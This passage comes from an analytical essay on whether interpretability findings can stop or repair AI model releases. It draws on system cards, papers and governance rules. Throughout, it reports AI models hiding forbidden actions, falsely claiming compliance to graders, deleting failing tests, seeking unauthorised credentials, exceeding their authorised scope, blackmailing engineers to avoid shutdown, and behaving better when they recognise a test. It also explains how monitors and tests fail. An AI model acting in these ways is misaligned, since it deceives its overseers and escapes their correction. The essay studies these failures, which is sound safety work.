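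The features did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified its behaviour in 1 of 16 trials with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. After seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked the model about particular policies until the bias became obvious. It succeeded in 15 trials with each of two of the black-box tools.

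These results depend partly on the investigator, and a more capable one might learn more from the same features. Three of the five white-box tools recorded the suspect model's activity on 50 general questions, so a behaviour that appears only in a particular setting might not show up in the recordings. This may be why no white-box tool helped to find the model that treated Anthropic's researchers differently. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training.

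The benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report a flaw in a model that had none, because all 56 models had a planted flaw. A trial could also count as a success when nine out of ten guesses were wrong. A developer deciding whether to release a model would need an easy way to check each guess. For some behaviours, questioning the model is enough. In the regulation case, the investigator found a lead in internal evidence and confirmed it from the model's answers.

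### Internal evidence in an audit report

Investigators have to explain their findings to people who took no part in the investigation. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) tested how evidence from inside a model affects such reports. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was asked to report what 60 passages from AI laws and policies required and to cite evidence for each claim. Some of the evidence came from the text of the passage, and some from the internal activity of another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. Yoo varied the evidence across ten conditions, producing 600 reports, and reviewers scored 240 of them from 1 to 5. The table compares three of the conditions. Higher scores are better except in the last column.

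| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were about as correct as before, but their claims were much less closely tied to the passage. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were the most useful. However, the combined package contained about 23 items on average, compared with about 3 for the extracts and notes, so its size and variety may explain the improvement. Both packages with internal evidence led to more misuse in all 60 cases.

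Yoo also gave the report writer internal evidence from the wrong passage, with no indication of the mismatch. The writer cited this evidence almost as often as it had cited relevant evidence, 9.65 times per report compared with 10.13. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, because the writer had interpreted the passage correctly but then cited irrelevant evidence for its conclusions. Only 3 of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak.

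The study shows how persuasive a readable label can be. The writer cited 93 per cent of the available autoencoder labels when they were relevant and 96 per cent when they belonged to another passage. The study can't show whether internal evidence would help an auditor catch a deceptive model, because someone can read a policy passage without knowing anything about a model's internals. In a separate experiment, Yoo copied activity between runs of Gemma to see which parts affected its answers to simplified questions. The effect was narrow and disappeared when the wording around the question changed.

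A human engineer would probably be harder to fool than a small language model. But developers now use language models to sort and summarise much of what they find inside other models, so the same mistake could affect a release decision before any person has seen the evidence. The number of references to internal features in a safety report is a poor guide to whether they support its conclusions.

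### What Anthropic saw inside Claude Mythos Preview

Developers publish their findings in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and release decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes an unusually large effort to study a model's internals before release. Besides a sparse autoencoder, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. These descriptions can include made-up details, so researchers gave weight to a concept only if it came up consistently.

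The most serious findings concern concealment. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model for their own work on 24 February. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. In one case, the model came across an answer it had been instructed not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this and adjusted the presentation to avoid suspicion.

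When researchers examined the model's internal activity during such episodes, they found active features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that turned up the forbidden answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. It would have been harder to distinguish the accident from the cover-up using the transcript alone.

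But the problem could have been found without internal evidence, because the model's actions were visible and it had written openly about not wanting its answer to look implausible. The internal evidence mainly helped to settle what the behaviour meant. Anthropic trained the model further with these incidents in mind, and found no clear cover-ups by the final version.

Internal monitoring had a more direct effect during training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged any transcript in which one of these features was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. Software then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

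A flag of this kind means very little before someone reads the transcript. By design, each feature flags about 1 per cent of transcripts even if they are all as ordinary as the comparison set. If a developer monitored 50 unrelated features, at least one of them would flag

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

of ordinary transcripts. The threshold decides which transcripts to read, so a developer could not use it as it stands to decide whether to release a model.

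In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions. The company sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring revealed but, in line with Amodei's advice, never trained the model directly on the features.

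The verbaliser's descriptions also suggested that the model sometimes reasoned about how to satisfy an automatic grader without writing this down. In one training episode, the model broke a rule of the task and falsely stated in its code that it had complied. The descriptions mentioned deceiving a checker, but the model's written reasoning didn't. In another episode, the model deleted a test that its own changes had caused to fail. Descriptions of about a tenth of the text mentioned grading, though the autoencoder found no feature for it. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model did.

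Such a test can show that the obvious interpretation of a feature is wrong. In another episode, an early version of the model searched for login credentials that it had no permission to use, and a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model searched less often and refused more often, the opposite of what we would expect if the feature simply drove the search. They suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so a weak signal may lead the model to consider the action while a strong one prevents it. If they are right, an active feature for wrongdoing could be a sign that the model is about to stop.

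### Recognising a test

In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos Preview had considered, without saying so, whether it was being tested.

The percentage depends on whether one counts conversations, single turns or complete tests. In these tests, another language model plays the user and can restart the conversation several times. Of the resulting conversations, 71.3 per cent showed no unstated recognition, leaving about 29 per cent. Among single turns, only 7.6 per cent showed recognition, stated or unstated, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Most complete tests contained at least one sign of recognition, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the evaluation.

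Anthropic also applied the method to 465 transcripts of its staff's real work and found signs of recognition in 7 of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3 per cent), so the method doesn't produce such signs in every setting. But a separate probe for recognition agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so the 29 per cent is a rough estimate.

Anthropic considered the rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, the tests gave it a reasonably complete picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations. This is less convincing because recognition was particularly common in scenarios about being shut down, acting with great freedom when the stakes were high, and discovering wrongdoing during routine work. If 100 of 1,000 test conversations were about shutdown and the model recognised 80 of them as tests, the overall rate could still be 29 per cent, but only 20 conversations would show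 how the model responds to a shutdown it takes to be real. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would also score well.

The researchers examined the problem more directly by suppressing three related patterns in an early version of the model, one each for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They also steered the model with random patterns to check that steering didn't cause bad behaviour merely by disrupting the model.

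Suppressing any of the three patterns moderately increased bad behaviour. The model's cooperation with misuse increased most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The tests had therefore made this version look somewhat better than it was. But even with the patterns suppressed, it behaved better than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. A customer already using those models would have had little reason to reject this one because of the finding.

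### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public. It gave the model to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. The model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic feared that attackers would use this ability if everyone had access. The company's voluntary safety policy did not require the restriction.

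The internal findings had little apparent influence on that choice. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin. It still rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, reasoning that people give a more capable model harder work and watch it less closely, so its rare mistakes can do more damage. Anthropic advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm. This advice followed incidents that staff had seen in use. In one, an early version was asked to stop one experiment and shut down other people's as well.

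### The Claude models that followed

Later in April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* describes its system card in detail. When researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for being monitored or for behaving differently when observed, it sometimes engaged in what the card calls "genuine deception", though the rate remained low. It invented data, claimed to be human, and inserted a fake vulnerability into some code.

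So the reported finding is broadly correct, although on this account the deception followed from suppressing the patterns related to being watched, rather than the pattern for being tested. The two can affect behaviour differently. For example, an employee may know both that a fire drill is a drill and that her manager is watching, but only the second may affect whether she uses the lift.

Mowshowitz takes the result as a sign that a desire not to get caught was restraining Opus 4.7. A less worrying explanation is that the suppressed patterns overlap with whatever normally keeps the model honest, so suppressing them also makes it less honest. Steering with random patterns, as in the Mythos Preview experiments, can rule out general disruption but not this overlap. To test which explanation is right, researchers could convince the unsteered model that nobody will check its work and see whether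 the same deception appears.

Anthropic gave the finding little weight in its stated assessment. It judged Opus 4.7 not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on any of the main risks, and left its overall rating of alignment risk unchanged from Mythos Preview. Worse results from ordinary tests didn't prevent the release either. According to the website All Things How, Opus 4.7 cheated on 45 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks, the same rate as Opus 4.6. When the instructions discouraged cheating, the rate was 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. A developer has a reason to release a model despite a known fault if an instruction mostly corrects it, but nobody could offer customers an equally simple instruction to make the model behave as if it were always being watched.

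Within a month, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.7, even though Opus 4.7 took reckless actions more often. The models' difference in ability explains this better than anything found inside either one. Mowshowitz reports that in tests against one version of Firefox, Mythos Preview completed a full attack in 72 per cent of attempts and Opus 4.7 in 1.2 per cent. A rare reckless action by Opus 4.7 would usually do less harm, and so would deliberate misuse of it.

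Outsiders can't easily check a developer's summary of what it saw inside a model. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic tried the unusual remedy of asking another of its models, Mythos Preview, whether the published alignment assessment was fair. Mythos Preview seems to have had access to internal discussions, and its answer was that the assessment was fair, if mild in places. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suggested testing whether the answer would change if Anthropic made the assessment unreasonable. Without such a control, approval from the company's own model adds little, and outsiders still can't see the evidence.

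Anthropic had reported tests that suppress recognition before April, in its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. The results for Mythos Preview were similar to those for earlier models. A company that has released one model with a certain finding may have trouble treating the same finding as a reason not to release the next.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, Anthropic judged the new model by comparison with an old one and concluded that it did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, adds that the new model more often said that it suspected a test than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, and that Anthropic again kept its alignment risk rating at "very low". Results from Petri, Anthropic's own open-source testing tool, indicated the opposite on evaluation awareness, but Anthropic seemed confident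 that those results were wrong.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the methods justify so much confidence. It argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write. It also argues that the evaluators' agreement may reflect shared assumptions, because most of them belong to the same family of models. The essay does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The concern about shared assumptions also applies to some white-box work, since the verbaliser for Mythos Preview was a version of that model.

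By July, Anthropic was comparing new models with Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties" and notes that Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. This comparison is reasonable for judging the risk a release adds, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model of that ability could already use Fable 5. But a concern that Opus 5 shared with earlier models would not be "new" and so would not count against it. A series of such comparisons could therefore leave an old finding unresolved as long as it didn't get worse.

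### OpenAI's two Astra models

A model's internals matter more as evidence when its written reasoning is less reliable. Anthropic discovered that a training error had exposed the reasoning of several Claude models to the process that scored them. The error affected 7.8 per cent of training episodes for Opus 4.7, according to Mowshowitz. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, which would make a clean chain of thought even weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

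OpenAI faced a related problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026 although the model's chain of thought had reportedly become harder to monitor. This adverse finding is unusual because it concerns the ability to detect bad behavior rather than the behavior itself. Harder monitoring makes other bad findings less likely, and a developer could easily mistake their absence for a good sign.

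Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, meaning tests that OpenAI ran itself. Testers can check whether a model exceeds its scope without looking inside it, by giving it a limited task and recording what it does. It is unclear whether OpenAI also studied the model's activations, but the reported reason for shelving the release doesn't depend on that.

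This fits Redwood Research's prediction that people will want to see a model do something bad before they take a costly step. It also supports judging AI by its behaviour, at least for flaws that the model doesn't hide during tests.

### Whether an internal finding has stopped a release

No developer is publicly known to have stopped a frontier release mainly because of an interpretability finding. Mythos Preview comes closest among the Claude models, because Anthropic restricted it and published worrying evidence from its internals, but the company attributes the restriction largely to the model's skill at cyberattacks. The release of GPT-6.1 Astra was stopped, but reportedly because of the model's behaviour.

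Internal evidence did play a formal part in one earlier decision about Mythos Preview. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen kinds of checks. In one, they ran behavioural tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. A bad result could have delayed internal use. That matters because a model with access to a company's systems can do damage even if it is never released to customers. The specialists found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed their findings before lifting the block.

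The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Anthropic later concluded that the checks had included too few of the long tasks in which it occurs. The behaviour was also rare, which made it harder to detect. If a model covers something up in one of every 100,000 interactions, a review of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including a case. White-box methods can't analyse the activity behind a cover-up that doesn't happen during the test, unless the tendency leaves some trace in ordinary work.

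Public records may also omit cases where internal findings stopped a release. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. A developer that abandons a version during training usually has no card to publish and little reason to announce what it found. Nearly all published findings from inside frontier models come from models their developers had already decided to release. The older cases of predictive systems have the opposite bias, because the stopped systems attracted the most attention.

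## Whether a flaw found inside a model can be repaired

Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview covered up forbidden actions. Anthropic trained the model further and found no clear cover-ups by the final version. Supporters of the adoption rationale expect most adverse findings to end this way. In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, holding back everything the inspection flagged gave an average value of 5.25 per system, and repairing the flawed ones raised it to 7.0. The higher figure was based on the assumption that engineers could repair every flaw they found without making the system less useful, and would know when they had succeeded.

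### What each response requires

People can respond to an adverse finding by removing the cause and retraining the model, suppressing the internal feature responsible, restricting or monitoring the model's use, or abandoning the model.

To remove the cause, engineers have to know what in the training produced the flaw. The firm with the weld classifier knew about the chalk marks but not about the camera angle, so its first repair failed.

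Engineers can suppress a feature without knowing where the flaw came from, but they need to know which pattern of activity produces the behaviour and what else that pattern does. A feature's label may mislead them. In Mythos Preview, strengthening the feature for risky code made the model's behaviour better, so suppressing it might have made the behaviour worse.

A company that restricts a model's use needs to know only where the flaw matters. If a translation model makes mistakes in contracts, a restaurant can still use it for menus. Monitoring requires a detector with a known error rate that can detect the flaw as it happens. Orgad and colleagues cite methods that use a model's internal mechanisms to detect failures on inputs unlike its training data.

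A buyer can abandon a model without being able to explain its flaw, but should know what will replace it, because a rival product trained on similar data may have the same flaw.

### Training a failure out of a model

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner provide the best evidence that repair works. They had AI agents try to fix ten failures, including deception, hallucination, social bias and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Rather than planting each failure, they picked an open model of 2 to 7 billion weights that already did poorly on public benchmarks for it.

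The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, in teams of five, for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, look at the scores and try again. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

The measure of success on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

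(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another would score 30 per cent rather than 50.

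Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. For deception, they averaged 85 per cent over several runs. Methods from six experienced human researchers averaged 20 per cent, but the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas. For each failure, the model repaired with the leading method also scored higher than the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In Petri, where another model improvises difficult conversations, the repaired models did better than the original for almost every failure and length of conversation.

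These repairs are real but incomplete, and closing 26 per cent of a gap leaves most of the problem in place. According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the paper's appendix shows that scores for following precise instructions fell with all ten of the chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The researchers would have rejected a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop with every method is hard to attribute to chance.

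Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the same Petri score that the researchers then reported, so the comparison may make the repair look more effective than it was.

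These failures were well characterised, as the paper's title indicates. Public benchmarks could detect each one, and the agents could see within an hour or so whether a change had helped. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports similar success with an earlier agent on sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. There may be no such benchmark for a flaw found through interpretability. Early versions of Mythos Preview covered something up in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic would need about 300,000 interactions without a cover-up to be 95 per cent confident that the rate after a repair was below one in 100,000. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work with when a failure is rare or unknown.

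The agents trained better behaviour into the models without necessarily learning why the old behaviour had arisen. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did investigate why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Some part of the training, perhaps the exercises meant to make the models helpful and harmless, might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Alternatively, the safety training might have had gaps.

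The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the model in the scenarios was acting on its own with software tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training exercises substantially reduced the bad behaviour, even though the model didn't need the tools. The behaviour also improved during later training, so that later training was probably not the cause. Kutasov and colleagues reached this diagnosis by changing the training data and measuring the results, so engineers can sometimes find the cause of a flaw without looking inside the model.

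### Suppressing a feature

Engineers who can't find the cause may try to steer the model away from the behaviour each time it runs. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured how much this harms general performance. Raj steered four open models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, towards and away from seven behaviours, making 56 combinations. For each one, Raj looked for the setting with the largest effect that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit. Raj then tested that setting, unchanged, on new questions to see whether the effect persisted and the losses stayed within the limit.

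| Loss allowed on each benchmark | Combinations with a usable setting | Combinations that also passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 56 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 56 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 |

The first row may exaggerate the difficulty, because a setting had to be clearly within the limit to count, and that is hard to establish for a loss of one point with samples of this size.

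The three-point limit applied only to the three benchmarks Raj had used to choose the settings. On school mathematics problems, which were not among them, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations, partly because each test had just 64 questions.

Steering was also less dependable when the models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering away from sycophancy reduced it from 2.29 to 1.35. Steering away from hallucination increased it from 1.86 to about 2.08, and steering towards it had the same effect. A language model assigned these scores, and Raj didn't check them against human judgements. Still, a developer who tested this repair only on multiple-choice questions could have released a model that hallucinated more.

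Suppressing one behaviour may disturb another. According to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), several studies have found such effects, particularly on behaviours related to safety, but researchers disagree about whether the overlap between patterns predicts them. Raj found only a weak correlation (0.29) between the similarity of two patterns and the effect that steering one behaviour had on the other. An engineer therefore has to test the other behaviours too, because checking that the suppressed pattern looks different from the ones she wants to keep doesn't establish that a repair is safe.

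Steering also leaves the flaw in the weights, so if a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without steering and restore the original behaviour. For a flaw that retraining could remove, steering looks like a temporary fix. Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers compare any internal repair with careful prompting or a little extra training, and use the repair only if it works better.

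### Repairs that change only the reading

Suppose an insurer's chart shows that its pricing model discriminates by age, and the regulator tells the company to fix it. Xin, Hooker and Huang's misleading partial dependence plots show that the company could change the chart instead of the prices. Huang and Hooker call this "interpretability arbitrage", because a company can satisfy its regulator without treating any customer differently.

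They recommend examining how the model treats defined groups of real customers, for instance by age band or location. The same comparison can test a repair. If young drivers paid €300 more than similar older drivers before the repair and pay €295 more afterwards, the repair may have changed the chart, but it has barely reduced the price gap. According to UNSW BusinessThink's account of the research, regulators should also use several explanation methods and look at curves for individual customers as well as the average, since a distortion is harder to hide in both.

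An insurer would have to mislead its regulator deliberately, but a developer could make a similar mistake in good faith. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide a behaviour rather than stop it. Kutasov and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they trained models on scenarios resembling their own test.

Kutasov and colleagues began with about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a temptation much like those in the test. Training on these examples reduced bad behaviour on the test only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the figure fell to about 3 per cent, and with more data to about 1 per cent. But this training did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far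 from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was hiding anything. It had learned to behave well in one kind of situation, and the test no longer indicated how it behaved in others.

A different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better. They produced the same improvement on the blackmail test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did better on the broader assessment. Because these examples were so unlike the test, the test could still serve as evidence.

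### Why a test loses its value

Blackmail scenarios, probes and heat maps are useful because they stand in for behaviour that nobody has observed. Training on one of them improves the result whether or not the unobserved behaviour changes. Similarly, if a driving examiner always uses the same route, a pass tells the examiner little about how candidates drive elsewhere once they have found out the route and practised it.

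In the earlier example, the inspection flagged 175 of the 1,000 systems, of which 90 were flawed and 85 were sound. Suppose developers retrain all 175 until none is flagged, and this cures half of the flawed systems but only hides the flaw from the inspection in the other half. About 26 per cent of the retrained systems are then still flawed, and at the earlier payoffs deployment is worthwhile only if that figure is below 20 per cent. Repeating the same inspection would not help to find the flawed systems, because all 175 would pass.

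A different test could still help. If it were as accurate as the original inspection was, and unaffected by the retraining, it would pass 135 of the 175 systems, and 13 per cent of those would be flawed.

| Policy for the 175 flagged systems | Systems in use out of 1,000 | Flawed systems in use | Average value per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold them all back | 825 | 60 | 5.25 |
| Retrain until the flag disappears, then release them all | 1,000 | 105 | 4.75 |
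| Retrain, then release those that pass a different test | 960 | 78 | 5.70 |
| Repair every flaw perfectly | 1,000 | 60 | 7.00 |

If retraining repairs half of the flawed systems, releasing them all without another test is worse than never attempting a repair. Retraining would have to repair more than about 61 per cent of them for such a release to do more good than harm. Even mediocre repairs are worth making if the systems are tested again afterwards. This supports the adoption rationale, but only if the developer has kept a second test in reserve.

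Developers should therefore decide in advance which tests they will use to improve a model and which they will use only to judge it. Chen and colleagues did this. Their agents worked to improve scores on one group of benchmarks. The researchers then used a benchmark the agents had never seen to choose among the leading methods, and kept Petri for a final test that influenced neither step.

The researchers had good reason to keep a test that played no part in choosing the method. If 150 methods all truly closed 50 per cent of a gap, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would probably be around 63. The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

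A reserved test can still miss the same problems that the repair missed. In the main experiments, a Claude model devised the repairs, and another Claude model conducted and scored the Petri conversations. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may make similar errors. It adds that when agents are under pressure to produce good results, the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this could create false confidence, even if no agent intends to deceive anyone.

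Confirmation should therefore come from a different kind of evidence where possible. To check a repaired weld classifier, the firm can photograph welds on a production line that was not used in training. Confirming that a language model no longer deceives people is much harder. A developer could combine new scenarios, tests written by outsiders, close monitoring of early use and a probe that it had never used in training. New scenarios are evidently worth including, because after the progress on blackmail, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described frontier models that altered records and hid a change to some code in other simulated settings.

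### What "unfixable" can mean

Some flaws cannot be repaired, even in principle, because the requirements conflict, as Amsterdam's measures of fairness did. The city could choose which measure to equalise, but better engineering would not have removed the need to choose.

Orgad and colleagues make a weaker claim about hallucination, bias and vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. These problems persist or get worse as models grow, which they take as a sign that the cause lies in how developers currently build models. If so, a different kind of model might avoid them. A persistent problem can also be partly repaired. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study reduced both hallucination and bias, although they worked on small models and eliminated neither.

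More often, "unfixable" means that nobody can repair the flaw with current methods, so the verdict should be dated. After Claude 4, Anthropic did not know what was causing the blackmail, but within about a year it had a diagnosis and several treatments. A buyer told that a flaw is unfixable in this sense might reasonably delay a purchase instead of giving up on it. Sometimes engineers can make a repair but can't confirm that it worked, as with Amazon's edits to its recruiting tool. Such a repair is little more useful than no repair to anyone deciding whether to use the tool.

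A flaw may also be unfixable because repairing it would reduce performance too much. Developers want an agent to persist when its first attempt fails, but persistence may also lead it to exceed its authorisation. OpenAI may have faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Suppose a system would be worth 10 without its flaw, but the repair reduces its value to 5. The repaired system is still better than nothing, but a buyer should prefer a competitor's system that doesn't have the flaw and is worth 8.

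A developer loses sales if a repair makes its model less capable, but it may bear only part of the harm that the repair prevents. The developer's claim that a repair would cost too much is therefore weak evidence that the repair is not worth making.

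## Who can stop a deployment when a finding is bad

When a developer decides that a flaw would cost too much to repair, someone else may still want to keep the model from being deployed. What happens next depends on whether each person or body involved sees what researchers find inside the model, has the authority to stop its deployment, must act on a bad finding, and must publish it. The table summarizes the answers as of late November 2026.

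| | Sees internal findings | May stop a deployment | Must act on a bad finding | Must publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's executives | Yes | Yes | Only where their own safety framework requires it | A summary, for catastrophic risks |
| Outside evaluators working inside a developer | Some | No | No | No |
| CAISSI, the US testing unit | What developers share | No | No | No, and officials have told it not to |
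| US Commerce Department, with the White House | Through CAISSI | Yes, with export controls | No | No |
| Chief AI officer of a US civilian agency | What the seller shares | Yes, within the agency | Yes, if required safeguards are missing and she has not waived them | A summary of each waiver |
| European Commission | Can demand access | Yes, in the EU | No | No |
| UK AISI | What developers share | No | No | No |

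Developers see the most evidence, but they wrote most of the rules they follow. Governments can overrule a developer, but they usually depend on it for the evidence.

### Who decides inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its own set of rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

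The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic had always been free to rewrite the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The pledge was therefore weaker than many readers thought, but it gave an engineer who found the safeguards inadequate a published commitment to cite. Suppose Anthropic found the same irreparable tendency to conceal things in two models, one when it was six months ahead of its rivals and one when it was two weeks ahead. The company would be much less likely to pause the second time, even though the evidence would be equally strong.

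Before version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on deployment and shared it with the board. Under version 3, the company still makes the decision itself.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to deploy the model, and the board may reverse that decision. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards, but it must acknowledge this publicly. In November 2026 a spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety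 concerns over unreleased AI models*.

Both companies' policies deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It is much less clear whether they cover a finding that a model reasons badly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can revise it. The law is about events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't require a lender to report that its model rewards missed payments.

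Anthropic wrote a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a sign that the company will prepare one submission to comply with the law and another that states what it actually intends to do. A less suspicious explanation is that lawyers advise any company to promise a regulator only what it is sure it can deliver. Either way, the state probably can't enforce a company's most ambitious commitments.

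Anthropic's board could in principle overrule its executives. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors and that the founders effectively control the appointment of the other three. But all seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model by a couple of months for more testing. Directors who wanted a delay would also have to know about the finding, and they would presumably hear of it from the executives they might overrule.

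The founders and employees have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. Each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion, and NPR puts the employees' combined equity at about $232 billion. If holding back a model reduced the share price by 10%, the employees' equity would fall by about $23 billion.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. That day, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Eleven days later, he announced a delay of at least six weeks.

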